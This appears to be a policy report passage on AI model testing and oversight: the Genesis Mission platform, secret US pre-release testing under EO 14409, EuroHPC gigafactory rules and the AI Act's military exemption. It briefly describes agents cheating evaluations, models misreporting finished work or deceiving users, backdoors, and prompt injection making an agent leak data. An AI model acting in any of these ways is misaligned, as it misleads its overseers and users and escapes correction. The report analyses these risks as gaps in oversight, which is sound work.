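Laboratory staff test models for the platform. ModCon's safety and security team, eight people from three national laboratories, is developing AI agents to examine each project's model. The first agent reads the source code, design notes, weights and sample answers, and compiles a dossier. Others estimate how uncertain the model's answers are, help explain those answers, or attack the model to find weaknesses and defend against them. The model's developers then receive a report with suggested fixes. A separate evaluation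 team scores models on scientific tasks and publishes a leaderboard.

These testers can get deeper access than most outside evaluators because the dossier can draw on the model weights. But they work for the laboratories that build the models, and their stated subjects are security, accuracy, robustness and reproducibility. None of the tests Corley describes is designed to find out whether a model deliberately misleads its users.

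No programme on the platform appears to fund independent safety research. The 2026 funding call has 21 topics, from fusion to water supply, and the closest to safety research are cybersecurity for AI-driven science and AI for scientific reasoning. The mission's consortium of companies, universities and laboratories has working groups on model development and validation, data, computing, robotics and training. The closest thing to outside scrutiny is a planned evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI, and MITRE, a non-profit. They will evaluate AI agents that help protect power grids, water systems and hospitals, mostly by measuring how well the agents do the job.

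The published rules permit some risk research. The department's guide recommends open-source tools for attacking models and allows teams to use them on approved data and services. It suggests a second, independent tool for anyone testing OpenAI's models, because OpenAI bought the maker of one of the recommended tools in 2026. Under the cybersecurity topic, a university could plausibly propose to study whether a malicious document can make a scientific agent misreport its results.

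Such a team would need a laboratory or a company as a partner, and the department does not tell applicants in advance whether an idea fits a topic. Phase I projects have to assess whether AI gives scientists an advantage, and they must pass a review after six months to compete for a larger award. A team whose main finding was that the model misled scientists would weaken its own case for more money. The team would also have to bring its own tests, because in late October 2026 the American Science Cloud's Model Access Gateway (MAG) still listed model evaluations as "planned but not yet active".

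Openly released models may help outsiders more than the platform itself does. Argonne National Laboratory describes plans for Genesis models with downloadable weights and a technical report. A university could test these models on its own computers without an award or a partner, but it could not test any version that NNSA had retrained on secret data.

### The case for integration

Gil wants to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" platform, in which an AI system could propose an experiment, an automated laboratory could run it, and the results could improve the next proposal. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, argues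 that without a shared platform, researchers would each build their own AI systems.

The evidence so far falls well short of a doubling of the country's scientific output, which would be hard to measure in any case. At the April event, one team turned 95 data files into a searchable catalogue in under two hours. Lee interviewed scientists who use powerful X-ray and neutron sources, and they said they could already do all of the work they now do on the platform. They valued it because common tools make it easier to share models and methods with other laboratories, which is a real benefit for a university group that works at several sites.

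Integration also creates security risks. In its guide, the department warns against combining private data, untrusted documents and a way to send information out, because hidden instructions in a document can then make an agent leak the data. A platform that connects many datasets, agents and laboratories makes it easier to create that combination by accident. A single login for all the centres would be convenient for scientists, but anyone who stole one could use it across the centres.

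### Money, access and secrecy

The research institute IFP found that most of the funding for the first awards and the 2026 call came from the department's regular annual budget. Unless Congress adds money, Genesis projects will leave less for scientists whose research the department funds outside the mission. In a November interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has also asked Congress for more science funding and a law to make the mission permanent, but critics find his ambitions hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Microsoft has promised $40 million in computing and AI credits over three years, which will help some groups but will not pay doctoral students' salaries.

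On access, BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, a British analysis from December 2025, predicted that the early gains would widen the gap between large and small research bodies. The results are mixed. The department and its laboratories lead only 87 projects, and universities lead at least six of the 12 large awards from October. But those six include Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, which were already well resourced. A small college would have to find a laboratory or company partner before it could apply.

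Secrecy may be the hardest problem for universities. The Department of Energy encourages teams to share as much as they can, and its *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing* leaves their home institutions to check publications for security and export control. A separate rule from the Department of Energy (2025) keeps classified research private, along with "controlled unclassified" research, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. BISI noted that the order has no public conditions for classifying a model derived from other data. According to the department's AI guide, a model's output may need the same protection as the data that went into it. A university team that combined its own open measurements with restricted data from a laboratory could therefore find at the end of a nine-month project that it could not publish the model it had trained.

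## Secret government testing of advanced AI models

The US government tests some advanced AI models before their developers release them, and often before any shared cluster runs them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, did most of this work until 2026. An executive order in June 2026 gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. Testing is officially voluntary for companies, and the public sees very few of the results.

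### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. It cannot compel anyone to provide a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements that gave NIST access to their major models before and after release.

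By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that their developers had still not released. NIST did not list the models or give the results.

Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and the tester would then learn only that the safeguards worked. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. An alignment evaluator would also need the ordinary version, because removing the safeguards may change how the model behaves in other ways.

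CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. Evaluators from across the government can use the taskforce to join and comment on CAISI's tests. This helps with subjects such as weapons, where a specialist may recognise a dangerous answer but be unable to explain why to a colleague without a clearance. The May agreements allow testing in classified environments, though it is unclear how many of the 40 evaluations took place there.

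CAISI has little money for this work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### What the June 2026 order changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach to AI. One early plan would have had the Pentagon lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

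President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order, which is mainly about cybersecurity, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the threshold, and it gives NIST only a consulting role.

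Under the order, a developer that chose to take part would go through these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They could include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find weaknesses in their own systems.
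4. The developer releases the model more widely. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for this.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The order is badly worded on one of its most important points, which is what the NSA's director decides. One sentence covers the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers. The next assigns "such a determination" to the director, who must consult other officials but doesn't need their consent. The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, goes further, concluding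 that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. US senator Budd (2026) took the sentence to mean that the director decides when to share assessments.

The order says only that "the Federal Government" will decide whether a particular model qualifies. In practice the NSA will probably have the main say, since it helps to run the secret tests. If so, a mistake in the threshold could go unnoticed, because the same agency would set the threshold and apply it.

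The NSA is a sensible choice for testing hacking ability. It has experts and secret knowledge of real attacks that a small civilian centre could hardly match. But it reportedly uses Mythos itself, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to an agency that spies on foreign computers. The NSA could therefore have its own reasons to keep some findings secret.

The order leaves a gap for shared clusters. Its testing section does not name the Department of Energy, which owns El Capitan and Venado, although other agencies can take part "as appropriate". The tests take place before a model is released, and the order does not require anyone to repeat them if a weapons laboratory later retrains its copy.

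### The unpublished August framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework to govern how developers take part. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over the framework with companies. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

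Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies at that review. An article on the AI Now Institute's website also lists Meta, Google and Nvidia. In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies but said the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

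The Trump administration's AI testing framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose government institute also tests advanced models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

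Without the text, universities, small developers and other outsiders cannot tell how the 30-day limit works, though the participating companies may know. Tech Policy Press pointed out that nobody had defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they end. If officials can restart the count whenever a developer changes the model, 30 days could become several months.

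### How voluntary the tests are

The order invokes no law that would let the government require testing, as Just Security noted. But the government can pressure developers in other ways. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

OpenAI had a milder experience. It planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch about twelve days later. Officials had not finished the framework at the time of either episode, so they were handling each release case by case.

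Critics say this amounts to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly ignore what had just happened to Anthropic. It also warns that a president could secretly favour one company over another, and asks Congress to require disclosure and court review. The think tank has long opposed the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that officials feared users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

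The critics are right that "voluntary" is misleading if a company can lose its product by refusing. No company has publicly refused a test under the framework, so it is hard to know whether the government would respond that way. A developer that objected would have a weak position in court if it relied on the order, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

Delaying a model's release also delays civilian researchers' access to it. A university group cannot test a company's new model until the group becomes a trusted partner or the company releases the model to the public. The order mentions sharing the government's assessments with researchers "as appropriate" but does not guarantee them a place among the partners.

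### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The officials were reportedly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

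A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials apparently thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the halt may have had as much to do with a struggle over responsibilities as with security.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and developers. In November, the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, said CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

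That description is too broad, because several documents have appeared since June:

- On July 8 CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with downloadable weights. The 21-page report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Its results on safeguards and security were mixed.
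- CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint study of another Chinese model's hacking abilities, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
- The centre has also issued guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. A draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it, is open for comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST.

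Both model assessments cover Chinese models, and CAISI does not appear to have published results for an American model since the halt. A laboratory can therefore read a detailed government assessment before deciding whether to install GLM-5.2 on a shared cluster, but for a new American model it probably has to rely on the developer's own report.

Security is not the only reason for the difference. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests, so the report reveals no company's secrets. Publicising the weaknesses of Chinese models also suits American trade policy. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for making test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The halt ended a voluntary CAISI practice.

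### CAISI's new name and weaker position

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not mean the centre now studies only models more capable than people. The centre does not seem to have gained any powers either. Under its published remit, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it still relies on voluntary agreements. It leads unclassified evaluations and helps the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies develop their own.

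The centre's independence has become less certain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the AI industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both outcomes are plausible, but the arrangement is too new to know its effects.

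The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. This turnover leaves the centre poorly placed to argue with the NSA over who tests what, or to insist on publishing an awkward result.

### What the tests measure

| Programme | What it looks for | Kind of evaluation |
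|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of American models | Risks such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons | Capability |
| CAISI's tests of adversaries' models | Capabilities, security flaws, foreign influence, backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour | Mostly capability and security, with some overlap with alignment |
| The classified benchmark under EO 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Capability |

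None of these programmes has the stated aim of testing whether an American model deceives its users. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

CAISI's work on foreign models comes closest to alignment evaluation. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal, such as a certain phrase or date. To find one, an evaluator has to compare the model's behaviour under different conditions, as in a test for deception. But a backdoor is usually deliberate, whereas a misaligned model may have picked up its bad behaviour in training without anyone intending it. CAISI could adapt its methods to American models, but backdoors and covert behaviour appear in its remit only in connection with adversaries.

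CAISI has also published a research article on cheating in tests of AI agents. Evaluators will overestimate the abilities of an agent that gets a high score by cheating, so even those who care only about capability have to pay some attention to honesty. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on evaluation methods alongside the national security tests. This research could leave room for alignment work, though the government has announced no such programme.

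NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, directs national security agencies to make advanced models widely available to their staff and requires that the AI systems they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A model that hid its mistakes from a weapons scientist would not be reliable, so an agency could use the memorandum to justify an alignment evaluation on a classified cluster. But the quoted words do not specify a test.

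Recent events show why capability tests are not enough. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into real companies a few weeks before the White House completed its framework. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network, not whether it will do so when its user asked for something else. A model that ignores its instructions could do serious harm on a shared cluster and still fall below the threshold for government review.

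### The security case against publishing

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. If testers discover that a new model can find serious flaws in the software that controls water pumps, and they publish the finding immediately, criminals will know which model to use and where to use it. The order sets up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate software repairs, and it makes sense to withhold the finding until those repairs are in place.

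Publishing the test questions would also make the tests less useful. A developer might train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the model's score would then be a poor measure of its ability to solve new problems. A developer could also adjust a model to fall just below a published threshold to avoid the review.

Companies also need some protection, because they hand over unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. The order provides for confidentiality and restrictions on disclosure. If details leaked, companies might stop volunteering their models. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding sensitive information about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

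These arguments justify hiding test questions, attack methods and unrepaired flaws. They are much less convincing as reasons to hide the length of a review or the qualifications for a trusted partner, since neither would help anyone attack a water system. The GLM-5.2 report shows that CAISI can publicly describe the general level of a model's cyber capabilities, at least when the model is already available.

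Delaying publication would meet many of the objections. CAISI could publish a short summary once a model was on sale and software companies had repaired the flaws it found. Alignment results may be easier to release, since a report that a model claims to have finished work it hasn't done usually doesn't help an attacker. Exceptions would include a phrase that reliably makes a model disobey its operator.

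Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. A university can repeat the work in a public government report on a model and point out a mistake. Only people with clearances and a need to know can check a classified benchmark, and they may all work for agencies that depend on the NSA's judgement.

### Outside assessors and auditors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside checks without opening the tests to everyone. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work mainly for the government but are not government agencies. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving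 cloud services.

These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and Pentagon contracts, so they could start sooner than a new body. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and the centres do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money. Even a week's delay would matter in a 30-day window.

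The assessors would be independent of the companies but not of the Pentagon, which would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They could catch a technical error in the NSA's benchmark, much as one weapons laboratory reviews another's work, but would find it harder to publish a conclusion that embarrassed the Pentagon. This would be a real improvement on the present arrangement, but not independent safety research.

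The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so applicants could see whether they were eligible. At present, a hospital or university denied early access has no public standard it can use to challenge the decision. These criteria would reveal almost nothing about the secret tests, and the government could adopt them without waiting for the assessors.

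The companies have separately promised to hire auditors. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI developers to police themselves under the voluntary White House accord. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had until December 31 to appoint outside auditors, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later. The auditors may therefore start work before they know what standards to apply. In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the accord, according to ABC News.

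It is unclear whether these auditors may see classified test results. Being hired by OpenAI or Google would not be enough, because a company cannot grant access to government secrets. Each auditor would need a clearance, and the responsible agency would have to decide that the auditor needs to know the information. The NSA could routinely approve auditors with clearances, or always refuse them. Without access, an auditor could examine a company's own tests and ask how it had responded to the government's concerns, but might have no way to check the answer.

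## European supercomputers and the move from civilian to dual-use computing

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, began with mainly civilian aims. Two amendments, in December 2025 and January 2026, opened parts of the EU budget to dual-use computing and created a new kind of site, the AI gigafactory.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a legal body based in Luxembourg, runs the programme. Its members are the EU, the participating countries and industry associations. A Governing Board of representatives from the EU and those countries decides what to buy and who gets access. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* contains the basic rules and set up the Joint Undertaking in its present form until the end of 2033.

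### Who owns and hosts the machines

The EU's share of the computing time on a EuroHPC machine depends on how much of the cost it pays.

| Type of machine | Owner | Most the EU pays | Most of the time it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (1,000 petaflops or more) | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC JU with the host country or countries | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% |
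| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC JU, alone or with a group of companies | 35% of purchase costs | 35% |

Every EuroHPC JU supercomputer must be located in an EU member state. A "hosting entity", usually a national computing centre, operates it under a contract with EuroHPC JU. EuroHPC JU gets a share of the computing time, and the host country gets the rest or, if several countries paid, they divide it among themselves. EuroHPC JU owns JUPITER, Europe's first machine in the high-end class, and the Jülich research centre in western Germany runs it. EuroHPC JU and Germany each choose the projects for their own share of JUPITER's time.

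EuroHPC JU has a committee of scientists and engineers rank proposals for the EU's share of computing time and recommend which should get it. Under the regular scheme, an award lasts a year and starts within four months of the deadline. Academics, companies and public bodies apply through separate tracks, according to *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access Call open for European researchers*, a notice from LUMI, the centre that hosts a EuroHPC machine in Finland. Public-sector users pay nothing. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* says users must generally acknowledge the machine in their publications, help publicise their results and submit a final report.

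These terms suit independent safety research better than the terms for using American defence machines do. A university group that wanted to test an openly available model for deception would not need a military sponsor, and the 2021 regulation would require it to share its findings. Only smaller companies working on their own innovations are exempt from that requirement. The group would get computing time only if the scientific committee ranked its proposal above others in physics, climate science and medicine. If EuroHPC rejected the proposal, the group could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies.

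### How civilian the old rules were

In 2021 a regulation of the Council of the European Union required that the use of EuroHPC machines "shall focus on civilian applications". This wording did not ban other uses, and the regulation's introduction allowed dual-use work in cybersecurity. Article 17(9) also required EuroHPC's executive director, at the EU's request, to give direct access to the machines for cases that the EU considered essential for its security and defence. An arms company could not invoke this clause itself, but the EU could use it to bring in a defence project without the usual scientific competition.

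Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, had a stricter rule. Article 7(1) of its founding regulation requires its research to focus exclusively on civil applications. This limit applies to grants, but the EU's money for buying the supercomputers came from a separate fund, the Digital Europe Programme. Work funded by an ordinary Horizon grant therefore had to be civilian whichever computer it ran on, while a project with other funding could in principle use the same computer for defence work.

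By January 2026, the article on who may use EuroHPC machines no longer contained the phrase about civilian applications. The current text reserves most machines primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by smaller companies. Since a defence ministry is part of the public sector, some of its projects could presumably qualify. The list of needs that EuroHPC should serve includes "security-use needs", which the 2021 version did not mention.

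### The budget opens to defence

The first of the two amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), has been in force since December 23, 2025. It changes five spending programmes as part of the ReArm Europe Plan, the EU's response to Russia's war against Ukraine.

The Digital Europe Programme, which pays for supercomputers, gained a general aim of supporting dual-use projects and a specific aim of deploying and operating AI gigafactories. Defence was also added to the list of public-interest areas, including health, education and transport, that the programme can help to adopt advanced computing and AI.

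The regulation's best-known statement about gigafactories is less binding. Recital 4 states that they should become "key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. Recitals explain why lawmakers acted and help courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties of their own, so a gigafactory would not break this regulation by having no defence customers.

Horizon Europe still funds only civilian research, including through ordinary university grants, with an exception for the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, a scheme for start-ups and other small companies. The Accelerator's ordinary support can now go to products with dual-use potential if they also advance civilian use, and its investments in growing companies can go to critical defence technologies. The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*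 reports ceilings of €2.5 million for a grant and €30 million for an investment.

Another change could affect who gets to test AI models. For actions focused on dual-use technology, the Commission can bar organisations that are based in the EU but controlled from outside it, both from taking part and from using the resulting computers. The Commission must have security reasons and go no further than strictly necessary. A European branch of an American safety organisation could lose access even if its work was entirely civilian.

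### What Article 12b gives each body

The second amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), created the gigafactories, which are sites large enough to develop very large AI models and run them for many users. Article 12b sets out who pays for and controls these sites.

A consortium, normally led by companies, builds and runs each gigafactory. The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment or buy computing time worth the same amount. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium pays for everything else. Under paragraph 13, the EU and the countries receive computing time in direct proportion to what they pay. If the EU paid 17% and the countries together paid another 17%, the consortium would control about two-thirds of the computing time, whereas public bodies control all of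 it on a high-end EuroHPC supercomputer.

Under paragraph 14, the Governing Board must set the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time, including "specific rules" for projects related to security, but it has no deadline for doing so. The rules cover only the EU's share, so they would not apply to a defence ministry using its own country's share or an arms company buying time commercially.

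The Board can adopt such rules only if the EU's representatives and at least 55% of the participating member states vote in favour. The states in favour must also contain at least 65% of the total population of the participating states. The EU can therefore block a rule on security projects by itself, which no single country can do.

Paragraph 18 gives each gigafactory a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that help to pay for it. The consortium manages the site, but needs this body's approval before it makes any of these changes:

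- an access agreement with a non-EU organisation that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests
- a substantial change of ownership, control or financial structure that affects the public interest
- a "significant change" in the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

The Council of the European Union did not define what counts as a significant change. Converting a whole site to military work would surely count. But if defence customers' share of the machine rose from 5% to 40% over several years, the consortium could argue that the gigafactory's purpose had stayed the same, because EU law already describes gigafactories as useful for defence.

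Two of the older safeguards, the open-science duty and the article on general use, do not seem to cover a gigafactory in which the EU only buys computing time. They apply to "EuroHPC supercomputers", which the 2021 regulation defines as machines that EuroHPC JU owns at least in part.

Paragraph 11 could help safety researchers more than any access rule. It allows the EU to give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models, meaning very advanced models that others can use freely. Projects must win an EU-wide competition and make their models widely available to scientists, companies and public authorities. If developers also release the weights, outsiders could test the models without access to the gigafactory.

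### The July 2026 tender

In January, the European Commission promised a call for AI gigafactories by the end of March (*EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities*, 2026). EuroHPC JU published it four months late, on July 28 (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It wants four medium-sized and three large gigafactories, and consortia had until November 12 to submit bids.

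A medium-sized gigafactory must start with computing power equal to at least 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about the same as JUPITER, and a large one with 40,000. Later expansions would take them to at least 75,000 and 100,000 respectively. Each gigafactory would cost an estimated €4 billion to €5 billion or more. The EU has committed only €1 billion in total, and a further €4 billion would depend on its next long-term budget. Winning bidders have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so most sites are unlikely to open before 2028.

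The tender uses the option of buying computing time, so EuroHPC JU will be a large customer of the gigafactories but will own no part of them. Its influence will come from its contracts and the public governance bodies. Open Future, a European digital policy group, sees a risk in relying on this market-driven model to increase Europe's technological independence, as it explains in its opinion article *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The model does, though, bring in private money that the EU could hardly replace from its own budget.

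EuroHPC JU gives defence-related research as an example of sensitive work that a gigafactory might host. An operator that hosts such work must add physical protection and stronger cybersecurity. Bidders do not have to provide for formally classified information, which is outside the tender's scope. A defence contractor could probably train a model for sorting satellite images at a gigafactory if the images were unclassified, but work on secret weapons data would need another machine.

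The consortium must screen everyone who asks for access, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of the site. The public governance body monitors the types of user and how well the screening works, but it can only "suggest" further measures if it finds a weakness. Large commercial customers may run their part of the machine with considerable autonomy. A university with publicly funded time would therefore have no right to examine a model that a cloud company was running in the same building.

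### The missing rules

EuroHPC does not appear to have adopted the security rules that paragraph 14 requires. *Documents*, EuroHPC JU's public list of publications, includes no Board decision dated July 23 to November 23, 2026 whose title refers to such rules. None of the decisions that EuroHPC JU published between March 11 and May 4 has such a title either. However, the Board may have adopted the rules between May and July, or included them in a wider decision, such as one of the nine amendments to its 2026 work programme. The Board also has little reason to hurry, because no gigafactory is in operation.

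The Board can write special access rules. In 2022 it decided that projects of strategic importance to the EU could have free computing time without competing for it, according to EuroHPC JU. Destination Earth, which is building a detailed digital model of the planet, has received time this way, and in October 2026 the Board endorsed its selection for more in 2027 and 2028. A comparable rule for security projects would need to specify who can propose them, whether scientists review them and how much about them stays confidential.

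No published decision on those lists has a title about testing AI models for safety either. Neither amendment requires such tests, and the tender's sections on security and dual-use work cover users, data and buildings. The tender does call for gigafactories to offer customers "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" and auditing tools in their most complete service package. These products are for customers and don't give outside researchers the right to examine anyone's model.

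The tender also requires each gigafactory project to comply with the EU's AI Act, so any legal duty to test a model trained there would come mainly from that law.

### The AI Act's military exemption

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry, a company or a university does the work. Training a system on a civilian machine rather than a defence one, or the reverse, does not change whether the Act covers it.

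The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use models. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model at a gigafactory and sells it across Europe, and a defence ministry adapts a copy to help choose military targets. The Act covers the company's commercial model but exempts the ministry's targeting system. If the ministry later lends that system to the police, the exemption does not cover the police's use. According to the Act's recitals, whoever puts the system to the new use must make sure it complies.

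The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. On a shared cluster, this exemption could cover most of the civilian researchers' work, and the defence exemption could cover most of the armed forces' work.

For commercial general-purpose models, the Act is stricter than the voluntary American system. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate and attack their models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Even the smallest gigafactory in the tender could reach that number in about 12 days if its chips averaged 40% of their peak speed. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which CAISI cannot do in the United States.

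Some of this testing concerns alignment. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model, as well as the risk that it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the Act would not require anyone to repeat the tests on a copy that a defence ministry had retrained for purely military use.

### France and Germany

EU countries also have very different traditions of combining or separating military and civilian research. In France, the atomic energy commission (CEA) does both. Its military division designs the country's nuclear warheads and runs the defence supercomputers that simulate them. Simulation became essential after France ended nuclear testing in 1996. CEA also runs an open computing centre for academic and industrial users at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, an arrangement that resembles the paired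 machines at Livermore.

The open centre is due to host Alice Recoque, a high-end EuroHPC machine. EuroHPC JU published the Board's choice of supplier in March 2026. CEA will operate the machine, but EuroHPC will own it and award the EU's share of computing time. A weapons organisation will therefore manage the accounts and the building but will not choose the EU's projects. Researchers can benefit from CEA's experience of running very large machines, but they also depend on its judgement of what is safe to install. That judgement could matter to a group that wanted to let an AI agent attempt a cyberattack under controlled conditions.

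Many German universities have instead bound themselves to peaceful or civilian research through "civil clauses". The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986. The Technical University of Darmstadt, which runs the Lichtenberg supercomputer for its own scientists and others across Germany, followed in 2012. These clauses are not universal in Germany, and politicians have begun to oppose them. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that forbids its public universities to have them.

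A civil clause restricts the purpose of research, and that purpose is hard to judge when a model has many uses. Software that finds people in drone footage can help a rescue team or an artillery unit, and the university may not know which one it will help when it grants computing time. The clause binds only the university's own members unless the rules of its computing centre extend it to outside users.

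A university whose civil clause rules out military projects does not depend on a defence ministry for money or computing time, so it can criticise military AI more freely. But a strict clause might force its safety researchers to decline an invitation from the ministry to test whether a military model deceives its operators. The researchers could argue that preventing an accident is a peaceful purpose, and the university would have to decide whether it agreed.

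## Britain's civilian AI cluster and its government safety institute

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computer and a useful comparison for the American defence machines. A civilian ministry funds it, the university runs it, and its published access terms do not require a military sponsor or a security clearance. But defence researchers can also use it, and one of its named users is a government institute that now focuses mainly on national security.

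### Who pays for it and who runs it

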